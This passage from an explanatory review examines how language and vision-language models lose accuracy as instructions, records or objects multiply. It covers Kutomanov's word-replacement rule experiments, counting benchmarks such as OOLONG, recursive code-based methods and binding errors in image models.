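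In October 2026, Kutomanov published results from 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. He counted each place where a word needed replacing as a trial, for a total of 642,430. He analysed the results in log-odds, defined for a probability p as ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a model of the data can add the effects of several loads. The table gives his estimates.

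| Load | Change in the log-odds of a correct replacement |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of rules | −0.43 |
| A rule's place in the list | About 0 for the first eight, −1.05 for the 65th to 128th |
| Doubling the text length, beyond about 270 words | −1.60 at the start of the answer |
| Doubling the distance into the answer | −2.67 once the decline sets in |
| Share of the text's words that need replacing | About −1 at one in 16, −9.4 at all of them |

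Going from 1 rule to 128, which is seven doublings, lowers performance by about 3.0. Going from rare replacements to replacing every word lowers it three times as much. The raw results follow the same pattern. With eight rules, the model made about half the replacements correctly in a text of eight different words, but nearly all of them in a longer text with 64 different words. In this task, the number of rules is a poor measure of load unless the experimenter also states how often they apply.

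### What the estimate of 37 rules means

The capacity of 37 or 38 rules at 95% comes from adding up these reductions in log-odds. The log-odds start at 18.81, for a single rule at the beginning of a short text with few words to replace. Because some requests are harder than others, the log-odds for a typical request must stay above 4.97, not 2.94, for 95% of all replacements to be right. They can therefore fall by 13.84. Kutomanov subtracts about 2.2 for lengthening the list to 37 rules, then about 11 in total for the rules' positions in it. When every word in the text needs replacing, that condition alone lowers the log-odds by 9.4, and the remaining margin allows 18 or 19 rules.

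The result is not the number of rules at which accuracy falls to 95%, as Kutomanov himself points out. Any one replacement bears the cost of its own rule's place in the list, while the capacity charges for the places of all the rules together. By his formulas, the last rule in a list of 37 has a log-odds of

18.81 − 2.24 − 0.55 ≈ 16.0,

which means it should succeed more than 99.9% of the time under the same favourable conditions. Under less favourable ones, accuracy can be far below 95% with many fewer rules, as the text made of eight words showed.

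The favourable conditions also can't occur together. Each rule needs its own word in the text, and every word appears equally often. If a text of 100 words contains all the words that 37 rules apply to, at least 37% of it needs replacing. The capacity may still be useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but a developer can't use it to work out how many rules are safe.

### Losing the place in the text

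In 995 of the 2,958 answers, GPT-4o mini skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end, and this explains much of its apparent failure to follow rules. The original scoring compared each line of the answer with the line of the same number in the correct text, so after such an error it could no longer match the lines and counted the remaining replacements as wrong. At a given text length and share of words to replace, the number of rules did not affect how often this happened, but each doubling of the length multiplied the odds by about 11.

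The scoring also missed a type of error. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the published answers and found that GPT-4o mini often changed words that no rule mentioned, usually replacing them with a substitute word from one of the rules.

In a second paper, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (November 2026), Kutomanov matched answers to the correct text by content instead of line number. Suppose a text has seven lines and the model writes lines 1 to 4, repeats lines 2 to 4, then finishes with lines 5 to 7. The old method compared the repeated lines with lines 5 to 7 and marked them wrong. The new method treats the repetition as an insertion and finds the correct lines after it.

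This let him separate three errors: losing the place in the text, making a wrong replacement while keeping the place, and changing a word that should have stayed the same, which he calls a misfire. He applied the method to the October answers and found that at most 16% of the recorded failures were wrong replacements made in the right place. Where GPT-4o mini had kept its place, it made 94.6% of the replacements correctly. Misfires affected only 0.66% of the words that should have stayed the same, but there were so many of these words that misfires outnumbered wrong replacements by about 33,000 to 29,000.

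The October experiment was therefore largely a test of copying a long, random text in order. Kutomanov offers an untested explanation for why dense replacements are so harmful. He suggests that a model keeps its place by matching the last few words it has written with the same words in the original, and that a replacement word breaks the match because it doesn't occur there. If he is right, the failure is in selection, since the model still has the rules and the text but can't find which word comes next.

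### Seven models and a different standard

The November paper also compares seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA. The table's last two columns cover only replacements made while the model kept its place.

| Model | Capacity in rules, at 50% (95% interval) | Words into the answer when accuracy falls to 50% | Odds of a wrong replacement when every word needs replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 (32.8–40.4) | 18,382 (extrapolated) | 5.6 times as high |
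| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 (29.8–39.4) | 842 | 69 times as high |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 (20.9–26.4) | 169,628 (extrapolated) | 1.2 times as high |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 (15.3–23.2) | 4,524 | 0.013 times as high |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 (15.8–18.1) | 39,459 | 3.3 times as high |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 (13.4–15.9) | 932 | 0.16 times as high |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 (8.0–12.6) | 197 | About the same |

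GPT-4o mini's estimated capacity of 36.4 rules at 50% is about a fifth lower than the October paper's 44 to 46 rules at the same standard. The October paper's figure of 37 or 38 rules is for 95%, a stricter standard that should allow fewer rules, so its closeness to 36.4 is a coincidence.

Several changes could have caused the fall. In November, Kutomanov counted only replacements made in the right place, used more requests, included loads at which every answer broke down, and fitted the curves differently. He also stopped assuming that requests vary equally in difficulty at every load. He doesn't report how much each change contributed. Ignoring errors from losing the place might be expected to raise the estimated capacity, so the other changes probably outweighed it. The uncertainty ranges of the October and November estimates overlap slightly, so the difference could also be partly noise.

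Kutomanov changed the standard from 95% to 50% because the capacity at 95% had become unstable. If requests vary widely in difficulty, the typical one must be very easy for 95% of all replacements to succeed, so the threshold depends on the spread in difficulty. The new analysis showed that this spread changes with load, which left no single threshold to use. In one version, the capacity came out as either 5,071 words or 1.9, depending on the number of rules he assumed when calculating the spread. At 50%, easy and hard requests balance out and the spread has no effect. However, nobody would accept a model that gets half its replacements wrong, and Kutomanov acknowledges that 50% is far from working quality.

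The odd ranking raises doubts about what the capacity measures. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, comes first, ahead of its successor GPT-4.1 mini, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has half the capacity of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has the lowest capacity, yet in the range he tested, the number of rules hardly affected how well it followed them. Its capacity of 10 must be due more to the effect of a rule's place in the list, which the method adds up over all the rules. GPT-4.1 mini would lead by a wide margin if the models were ranked by the second column, so the seven models have no single order.

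Replacing every word made the two Gemini models more accurate when they kept their place. The odds of a wrong replacement fell about sixfold in one and nearly eightyfold in the other, perhaps because the models no longer had to select which words to change. But all seven models lost their place much more often when they had to replace every word.

Both papers are preprints by one independent author. He has published the code and the answers of four of the seven models. NVIDIA's terms prevented him from publishing the answers of the other three, the Nemotron models, and he keeps his method for choosing which loads to test private. Others can recompute the results for the four published models, as Sarkar did with the first set.

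### From random nouns to real prompts

The replacement task cleanly measures a skill that few real prompts require. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a test built from the instructions of working AI agents, with an average of about 12 requirements per set of instructions. Even the best models met every requirement in fewer than 30% of the sets. A developer who treated GPT-4o mini's capacity of 37 replacements as a safe limit for real prompts would therefore be misled. AgentIF doesn't show overload, though, because a model that met each requirement 90% of the time, however many there were, would get about the same result. Some of the requirements are also hard in themselves, such as conditional rules and descriptions of how to use tools.

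Real rules also differ in when they apply. Mittal's experiments combined formatting requirements with increasingly difficult tasks. Models most often broke requirements that applied at the end of the answer and hardly ever broke prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90 to 100%. A replacement rule applies throughout the answer, and the word to be replaced cues the model to apply it. The task therefore can't measure whether a model remembers a rule when nothing in the text brings it to mind, which is the usual problem with rules in long sessions.

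The errors that Kutomanov separated in November have counterparts in practical work. He cites *LLMigrate* (2025), in which GPT-4o, translating programs from one language to another, left out substantial fragments in 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and 47.4% of excerpts of about 700 lines, much as GPT-4o mini lost its place in long texts. Zhu and colleagues found that models asked to repair a program often change code that was already correct, which resembles a misfire. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary editing by about a third on average. The replacement task is therefore more likely to predict how a model handles long rewrites than how it follows a long list of varied rules.

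Kutomanov proposes using the replacement task to measure how much an ordinary prompt burdens a model. An experimenter would add a real prompt to the task, measure how much the model's accuracy falls, and express the fall as the number of extra replacement rules that would cause the same drop. This assumes that a paragraph about tone and safety burdens a model in the same way as more pairs of nouns, which he says nobody has yet established. A first test would measure a set of prompts whose failure rates are already known and check whether models break the rules of a prompt more often when that prompt causes a larger drop in accuracy.

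## Thousands of simple records to count

Film reviews test load more cleanly than a list of instructions does, because adding one review doesn't make another harder to judge. Chen and colleagues, who ran the film-review test described at the start, gave 16 models eight tasks of this kind. In seven, the model had to count items such as positive reviews, odd numbers, paragraphs in English, or uses of the word "women" in tweets. In the eighth, it had to add up the answers to short arithmetic problems.

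Nine of the models screened the records by judging them one at a time, usually 2,500 per task. A record passed if all nine models judged it correctly, and 88% to 100% of records passed, depending on the task. The other seven models, most of them stronger, did not screen any records. Each test prompt then contained between 2 and 2,000 records (at most 200 for news articles, which are long), and a model succeeded only if its total was exactly right.

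### From 20 records to 2,000

The models lost a little accuracy between about 20 and 100 records and clearly more above 200. At 2,000 records, every model's success rate was below 20%.

GPT-5 succeeded in 81.8% of tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.3%, averaged over all tasks and list lengths. Grok 4 came third with 70.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with 37.7%. These averages mostly reflect short lists, since 56 of the 77 combinations of task and length had 200 records or fewer. A model that passed every test on those short lists and failed every test on longer ones would average 73%.

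Models that reason before answering did much better. Qwen3-Thinking averaged 69.4%, while Qwen3-Instruct, which has the same number of active parameters but doesn't reason first, averaged 37.9%. The prompt asked only for a brief explanation and a total, so Qwen3-Instruct had to count with almost no written work. Schnabel and colleagues saw a similar gap on their majority questions.

### What a constant error rate would do

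Accumulated error alone can also produce a slow decline followed by a collapse. The table assumes that a model misjudges one record in 1,000, however long the list is. The last column allows for errors that cancel out, assuming that a model is as likely to include a record it should leave out as to leave out one it should include.

| Records | Every verdict right | Total right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 98% |
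| 100 | 90% | 91% |
| 200 | 82% | 83% |
| 500 | 61% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 31% |

The measured success rates are at most 40% from 1,000 records up and below 20% at 2,000. They are not far from those above, so any evidence of overload has to come from the individual verdicts.

### Wrong verdicts, wrong sums and broken answers

Chen and colleagues collected these verdicts in a second version of the test, in which 12 of the cheaper models had to label every record before giving the total. Some failures occurred with as few as two records. Above 100 records, between a quarter and nearly half of the failures combined a wrong verdict with an addition error. Malformed answers became much more common above 200 records and reached nearly 30% at 2,000. A few prompts were too long for the model, mainly in the language task, because text in other languages tends to use more tokens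 than English.

The models differed widely in how many records they misjudged when they failed. Grok 4 Fast misjudged at least one record in 22.4% of its answers, and in those answers it misjudged 117 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged at least one record in 13.4% of its answers, but in those it misjudged only 5.5 on average.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the error rate per record. Each model judged about 27,600 records for each of the five random samples. If the averages cover the answers with at least one wrong verdict, Grok 4 Fast got about 7% of the records wrong and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 0.2%. In the screening, when the records came one at a time and the difficult ones were still included, Grok's error rate on these tasks was about 1%. By this estimate, Grok made errors far more often when the records came in lists, even though the difficult ones had been removed.

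The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash don't show such a rise. A record can pass a single screening test by luck, so an error rate of 0.2% might already have existed during screening. If the model did about as badly in this version as in the main test, where it got more than 60% of totals wrong, wrong verdicts can't explain most of its failures. Most of its answers contained no wrong verdict, so the likely causes are mistakes in the sum and the format. The averages pool all the lengths, so none of these figures shows how the error rate changes between 100 and 2,000 records.

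The answers seldom included a warning that the list was too long for the model. In 171 of 4,620 answers, the model labelled the first records and left out the rest, nearly always when the list had 500 records or more. Only 27 of those answers suggested working in batches. Of GPT-5 Nano's 28 incomplete answers, 19 mentioned difficulty, while those from several other models never did.

### How far the output limit explains the collapse

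Chen and colleagues capped each answer at 20,000 tokens. That allows 100 tokens per record with 200 records, but only 10 with 2,000. In the second version of the test, the model needed several tokens just to write each record's number and label. A model that also reasoned about each record could easily run out of space before reaching the total, which would help explain why malformed answers increased with the number of records.

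The limit explains fewer of the failures in the main test, where the model had to write only a short explanation and the total. GPT-5 failed in 18.2% of those tests but gave an invalid answer in only 1.8%, and Grok 4 Fast failed in a third but gave no invalid answers. A few models gave invalid answers more often, notably MiniMax M2.5, at 16.1%. The limit may also have caused failures indirectly if models shortened their work to fit, but these results can't show whether that happened.

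### More records or more text

A list of 2,000 records is also a very long prompt, so a model could fail because of the number of records or the length of the prompt. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues added the same few sentences, marked as irrelevant, to every record, raising the average length from about 136 tokens to 326. For a given number of records, success rates stayed broadly the same, regardless of where in the record the sentences were added. The models did about as well on 500 padded records as on 500 plain ones, even though 500 padded records take up more tokens on average than 1,000 plain ones.

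They also compared the longest and shortest real records in each dataset. With the number of records fixed, the correlation between prompt length and success was between −0.05 and 0.12, never reliably different from zero. When the number of records also varied, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of records and −0.37 with prompt length. This second comparison is weaker evidence because prompts with more records are also longer.

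The results support the claim that the number of records matters more than length, but only within limits. The added sentences were neutral filler, identical in every record, which is the easiest kind to ignore. The padded lists had at most 1,000 records, and Chen and colleagues note that length might have a stronger effect in extremely long inputs.

*Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (2024), an older study with a different design, found a similar pattern when it varied how much of a prompt was relevant to the question. GPT-4o scored 52.0% with 2,000 relevant tokens in a prompt of 64,000, but 45.3% with 8,000 relevant tokens in a prompt of only 16,000. Length and the amount of evidence may also interact. Across 6,550 questions, *Beyond Context Length* (2026) found that extra length lowered scores more when a question needed a lot of evidence or evidence scattered through the text.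 However, the additional loss was only about 0.9 percentage points in each case when prompts went from fairly short to fairly long.

### Which records come first

If a model counted every record, the order of the records wouldn't matter. In the March study, randomly shuffling the lists changed the results very little, but shuffling leaves the labels spread evenly through each list. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, arranged the labels deliberately. They gave 15 mostly newer models a list of 2,000 records, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other, and asked which label was more common.

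A model can misjudge many records and still answer this question correctly, so accumulated errors can't explain a wrong answer. A model that judged each record correctly only 90% of the time would still count, on average, 1,080 records for the true majority, and independent errors would reverse the result about once in a billion tries.

The models nevertheless failed often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 81.7% of its valid answers and GPT-5.4 nano in 58.1%. Guessing would score 50%. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements of the same records, and the difference was about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half of them did worst when it was in the middle.

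The written reasoning of four models suggests that they miscount long lists because they don't go through every record. Chen and colleagues searched the reasoning for each record's number and found that, for 82% of the valid answers, it mentioned fewer than a quarter of the 2,000 records. They also read the reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of these, the model went through records from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. With lists of 100 or 200 records, the reasoning mentioned nearly every record.

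A model that judged only the first 200 records would identify the majority correctly about 92% of the time in a randomly ordered list. It would always be right if the majority records came first and always wrong if they came last. This shortcut reproduces much of the pattern, including the earlier finding that random shuffles make little difference. It would also make an exact count wrong, which fits the March study's clear drops above 200 records.

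Of the 30 answers whose reasoning mentioned every record, 29 were right. Those 30 may include easier cases, so this doesn't prove that mentioning every record would have corrected the other answers. Written reasoning also may not match what a model computes, and a model can judge a batch of records without listing their numbers.

Telling the models to process every record, or to count in groups and add up the groups, did not consistently improve results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 gave no valid answer about 90% of the time or more, often because they used up their 20,000 output tokens. Raising the limit to 100,000 for Qwen3.6-35B greatly reduced its invalid answers, but it remained strongly sensitive to order.

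### Oolong and the cost of labelling everything

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with more varied questions about large collections. Its synthetic half is built from ten datasets of short texts, such as news headlines and app reviews. Each text has a date and a user number. The model must work out each text's label, then answer questions about how common the labels are, how they differ between users, or how they change over time. A wrong count earns partial credit, 0.75 points if it is off by one and 0.06 if it is off by ten.

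The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. The model must count dice rolls or spells, and the correct answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. A program can't easily split the transcripts into separate records, because they contain irrelevant chatter and the players may discuss one roll at length or take it back.

The table gives selected scores out of 100 by input length in tokens. A synthetic prompt of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 330 film reviews or 2,500 app reviews.

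| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

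Longer inputs contain more records, so these scores can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of records. But they show that some models fail for a reason other than miscounting. DeepSeek R1 scored below a random baseline on the synthetic questions, although it handled one transcript better than several models that easily beat it on those questions. It tried to label every text in its reasoning and often ran out of tokens. In a sample of 2,400 of its attempts, 56.3% contained no answer and 75.7% broke off mid-sentence.

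Bertsch and colleagues let each model write as much as its provider allowed, but with synthetic inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro still used up its budget before answering on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored zero at every synthetic length, while the version that doesn't reason first averaged 40.7. Asking GPT-5-nano for more reasoning helped on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models plan their reasoning badly when almost every line matters, and that a quicker, less careful method would sometimes work better.

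Other models left many questions unanswered instead. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the synthetic questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 therefore answered about 17% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5 about 37%.

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether the models failed at labelling or at counting by writing the correct label beside each text. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger on longer inputs. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant records and combining them, which are the selection and use stages of the four. Labelling can fail too, as Grok 4 Fast's long runs of wrong verdicts show, but even with perfect labels a model would still have thousands of items to count.

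### Splitting the list and letting a program count

A program can count labels without error, so the model could label the records in small portions and leave the total to code. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested a general form of this idea in *Recursive Language Models*. Their system stores the prompt as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model only a short description of it. The main model then writes code that splits the text, calls a language model on the pieces and combines the results.

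They tested it on 50 Oolong tasks of about 131,000 tokens, and on 20 harder questions that require finding pairs of records that meet some condition in a text of 32,000 tokens. In the GPT-5 system, the smaller GPT-5-mini processed the pieces.

| Method | GPT-5, Oolong | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, Oolong | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code only | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
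| Code that calls a model | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 scored lower on Oolong when it used code alone than when it read the whole prompt. Code can count labels but can't judge what a text means, and Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Coder search for keywords instead when it couldn't call a model. Letting the code call a model raised GPT-5's Oolong score to 12 points above what the model scored alone. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain part of that gain, but not the improvement on pairs from 0.1 to 58.0. The average cost of an Oolong task rose from $0.14 to $0.43.

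A larger comparison also favours dividing the work. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports scores for GPT-5 on 199 synthetic Oolong questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2 with the full text in its prompt and 64.4 with the recursive system. An ordinary coding agent scored 71.8, so most of the benefit may come from working through the text with code, whether or not the system is built for recursion.

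Poorly chosen steps can make the result worse. Qwen3-Coder's Oolong score dropped when its calls could make further calls, because it often wrote faulty code and the errors spread. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, broken formats and much higher token use. Searching for relevant passages isn't a substitute for reading everything. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and code for the *Critical Role* transcripts, with at most five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read them directly.

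Dividing the work also does not stop errors from adding up. If a model judges 2,000 records in separate calls and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the total will usually be off by no more than two or three. That is accurate enough for a survey of film reviews, but not for an audit that needs the exact number.

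## Images with more than a few objects

A model processing an image must work out which colours and shapes belong to the same object, because an image has nothing like the line breaks that separate film reviews in a list. In 2024, the leading vision language models, which take images as well as text, often failed at this when a scene held more than about five objects.

These models cut an image into a grid of small squares called patches. An image encoder turns each patch into an embedding, and a language model processes these embeddings along with the tokens of the question.

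### Reporting a green T that isn't there

Suppose an image contains a green L and a red T. A model that registered only which colours and shapes were present would record "green, red, L, T". It would record the same list for an image with a red L and a green T, so it could report a green T in the first image. Psychologists call this error an illusory conjunction. The problem of keeping each object's features together is called the binding problem.

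The same confusion arises if a model represents each object as a vector for its colour plus a vector for its shape, then adds the objects together:

(green + L) + (red + T) = (green + T) + (red + L).

A model can keep track of which colour belongs to which shape by using a separate vector for every combination, or by keeping the objects apart, for example by their positions. Otherwise, the ambiguity grows quickly as colours and shapes are added. If each combination is either present or absent, the list "green, red, L, T" fits seven different scenes. A list of seven colours and seven shapes fits about 500 trillion.

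### Counting, searching and describing

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested whether the binding problem could explain why models failed at simple visual tasks. They showed flat drawings and rendered 3D scenes of coloured shapes to GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

In the counting test, each image held 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for 1 to 5 objects and dropped sharply at 6 or more. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when they were all identical. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3, had a similar limit when told to draw a given number of animals or foods.

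In an easy search task, the models had to detect whether an image of red circles also contained a green one. They were always right, even with 50 distractors. In a harder version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. With five objects, the models were right about 90% of the time (guessing would score 50%), and accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

The models also had to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects in each scene that could lead a model to combine features of different objects. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could report a yellow X. The descriptions contained more errors when a scene had more of these sets, and also when it had more objects.

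### Shared features or sheer number

In the counting test, changing the objects' colours and shapes affected the errors without adding objects or pixels, so neither image size nor the number of objects can be the only cause. Campbell and colleagues conclude that objects with shared features interfere with each other because the model represents them with the same resources. The number of objects still matters in their account, because interference becomes more likely as objects are added.

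In the easy search, a model can find a green circle among red ones by detecting green anywhere in the image, without separating the objects. Success with 50 distractors therefore doesn't show that the model can keep track of 50 objects.

Illusory conjunctions alone also can't explain the counting result. When every object is a red circle, moving a colour from one to another changes nothing, so the models must have failed in some other way to keep the objects apart. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it told the models to describe each object before giving the total. If the objects differ, these descriptions show which ones the model has already listed, but "red circle" written ten times does not.

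### Later scores on the same tasks

In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the same image generator to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also tried a simple aid, drawing three horizontal lines across each image and telling the model to scan it strip by strip. The table shows how often two of the models counted correctly in flat images.

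| Objects | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with lines | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 18% | 41% |
| 12 | 12% | 40% | 1% | 45% |
| 14 | 1% | 34% | 1% | 13% |
| 16 | 3% | 39% | 1% | 59% |
| 18 | 1% | 29% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 13% | 26% | 14% | 77% |

Claude and Llama 4 did no better without the lines, scoring 26% and 23% with 10 objects and 6% and 1% with 20.

Dividing the images into four strips with three lines raised most scores, but a higher score may not mean better counting. With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL did far better on images with 12, 16 or 20 objects than on those with 14 or 18, so it may have counted the objects in one strip and multiplied by four. This pattern did not appear with the 3D scenes. On ordinary photographs, the lines raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 30% to 36% and slightly lowered Qwen's.

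In the search task, Izadi and colleagues combined accuracy on images with and without the target so that a model that always answered "no" would score zero. Llama 4 scored zero on the flat images. GPT-4o scored 0.71 on flat images with 20 objects and 0.25 with 40, but it scored 1.00 and 0.89 on 3D scenes with the same numbers of objects. The number of objects it can handle therefore differs between the two kinds of image.

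The models in both studies are now at least one generation old, so their scores describe past performance. The 2026 experiments described below used open vision language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, because the methods require access to a model's internal numbers. The experiments help explain why errors happen, but they don't show how often the leading commercial models of 2026 make them.

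### How far the human comparison goes

People can tell at a glance how many objects are in a small group, an ability called subitizing. Campbell and colleagues put its limit at four to six objects, close to where their models began to fail. For larger groups, people have to count one object at a time or accept a rough estimate. When they must answer quickly, they also make illusory conjunctions, in which they attribute one object's features to another.

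Two other well-known estimates of human limits fit the comparison less well. The psychologist George Miller wrote in 1956 of a "magical number seven" in human memory and judgment, and Nelson Cowan later put the capacity of working memory at about four items. Those limits largely concern what people can hold in mind after the items are gone, whereas a vision language model can still attend to the whole image while it answers.

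Even the comparison with rapid counting has weaknesses. Campbell and colleagues took the human limit from earlier psychology experiments in which people had no time to count. The models they tested could first write a description of every object, and a person who did that would rarely miscount ten shapes. The models failed under easier conditions, which is in one way more surprising than the human limit, and their failure may have a different cause.

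A model's limit can also depend on its training. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on images with 6 to 10 objects to state the number of objects directly. Its accuracy fell to 0% on images with 11 to 15 objects. A model trained mostly on small groups could therefore have a limit near five without sharing any mechanism with human vision.

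### What the image encoder keeps

A model can't name an object correctly if its image encoder doesn't preserve which features belong together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of this information survives in DINOv2-Large, a widely used encoder. Each image contained 18 objects, each with a different combination of colour and shape, drawn from six colours and six shapes. They trained small classifiers to predict from the encoder's output which combinations were present.

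A classifier recovered 92% of this information from the embeddings of all the patches, while the best classifier recovered 48.5% from the single embedding that summarizes the image. A similar loss occurs in text search, where one vector also has to represent many separate items. Vision language models usually receive the patch embeddings, so encoding alone probably doesn't explain most of their errors on such images.

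Encoding can still contribute to these failures. Raising the input resolution of CLIP, another encoder, from 224 to 336 pixels let a classifier recover more of the information from a condensed version of CLIP's output, 56.4% instead of 47.7%. A classifier also recovered less from DINOv2 when objects partly hid each other. Huang and colleagues point out that a classifier's success doesn't show that a language model would use the same information.

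### Whether overlap predicts errors

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for interference inside Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To find a model's vector for "red square", they averaged its embeddings of red squares in single-object images and subtracted the average across all objects. They did this for 36 combinations of colour and shape.

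The researchers first checked that such vectors affect what a model reports. In 60 photographs, they replaced the part of each embedding that pointed towards the object's real colour with an equal amount of another colour. Across 300 replacements per model, the models named the new colour 85% to 96% of the time. Replacing a whole object, such as a red square with a blue triangle, succeeded in 78% of attempts for Qwen, 75% for Gemma and 36% for InternVL. These tests are causal because the researchers changed the model's internal numbers while keeping the image and the question the same.

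The vectors overlapped more when two objects shared a colour or a shape. Savietto and colleagues then gave the models search tasks with 2 to 40 objects and, for each image, found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's. Accuracy fell as that similarity rose, with a correlation between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar distractors led the models to miss real targets and to report ones that weren't there.

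This link between overlap and errors is only a correlation, and three features of the analysis may make it look stronger than it is. The researchers grouped the images by similarity before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation between individual images. A scene with more distractors is also more likely to contain a very similar one, so the measure partly reflects the number of objects. And because similarity depended mainly on whether two objects shared a feature, the vectors may predict errors little better than a list of the objects' colours and shapes would.

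A colour-matching task gives better evidence that the internal vectors matter. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a target colour. The overlap between vectors predicted a model's confidence better than distance on a standard colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures predicted which square the model chose about equally well. To show that overlap causes errors, an experiment would have to reduce the overlap in a crowded scene and check whether the model then answered correctly.

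### Restoring a lost position

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) came closer to a causal test of the errors themselves. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image and a caption that described every object except one, and the model had to add the omitted object. The middle layers computed that object's position, and later layers used the position to retrieve its colour and shape. In a related task, they swapped the position signals of two objects, and the model usually gave the colour of the wrong object.

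The position signal was weaker when objects shared many features. The researchers therefore replaced the model's internal numbers at one layer with an average from images whose objects were more varied and whose missing object was in the same position. The table shows how often the model then described the missing object correctly.

| Objects | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, position restored |
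|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The change recovered about half of the loss, so a poor position signal causes a substantial part of these errors. This part of the failure occurs at the selection stage, because the model has to locate an object before it can retrieve its features. But the method requires the experimenter to know where the missing object is, and Assouel and colleagues don't know what weakens the signal. The table also doesn't completely separate the effect of the number of objects from the effect of shared features, because all nine varied objects had unique colours and shapes, while the 16 varied objects had only nine colours and nine shapes between them.

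### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid binding errors by attending to objects one at a time, and several experiments suggest that models benefit from doing the same. In an analogy task, Campbell and colleagues showed GPT-4v three pairs of objects, either in one image or in three separate ones. The model named all the objects' features correctly in 85% of trials with one image and in 100% with three. Separating the pairs reduced how much the model had to process at once, much as splitting a text into chunks did for recurrent models.

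Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to separate the objects on its own. They first examined how Qwen2.5-VL searched images of 50 objects. Its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target, much as competing statements in a long prompt draw attention from the evidence. They observed this pattern but did not test its causal role.

They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to answer directly and another to point, which means writing each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. In the counting task, they trained both copies on 6 to 10 objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The direct copy failed on these larger groups, while the pointing copy still counted well.

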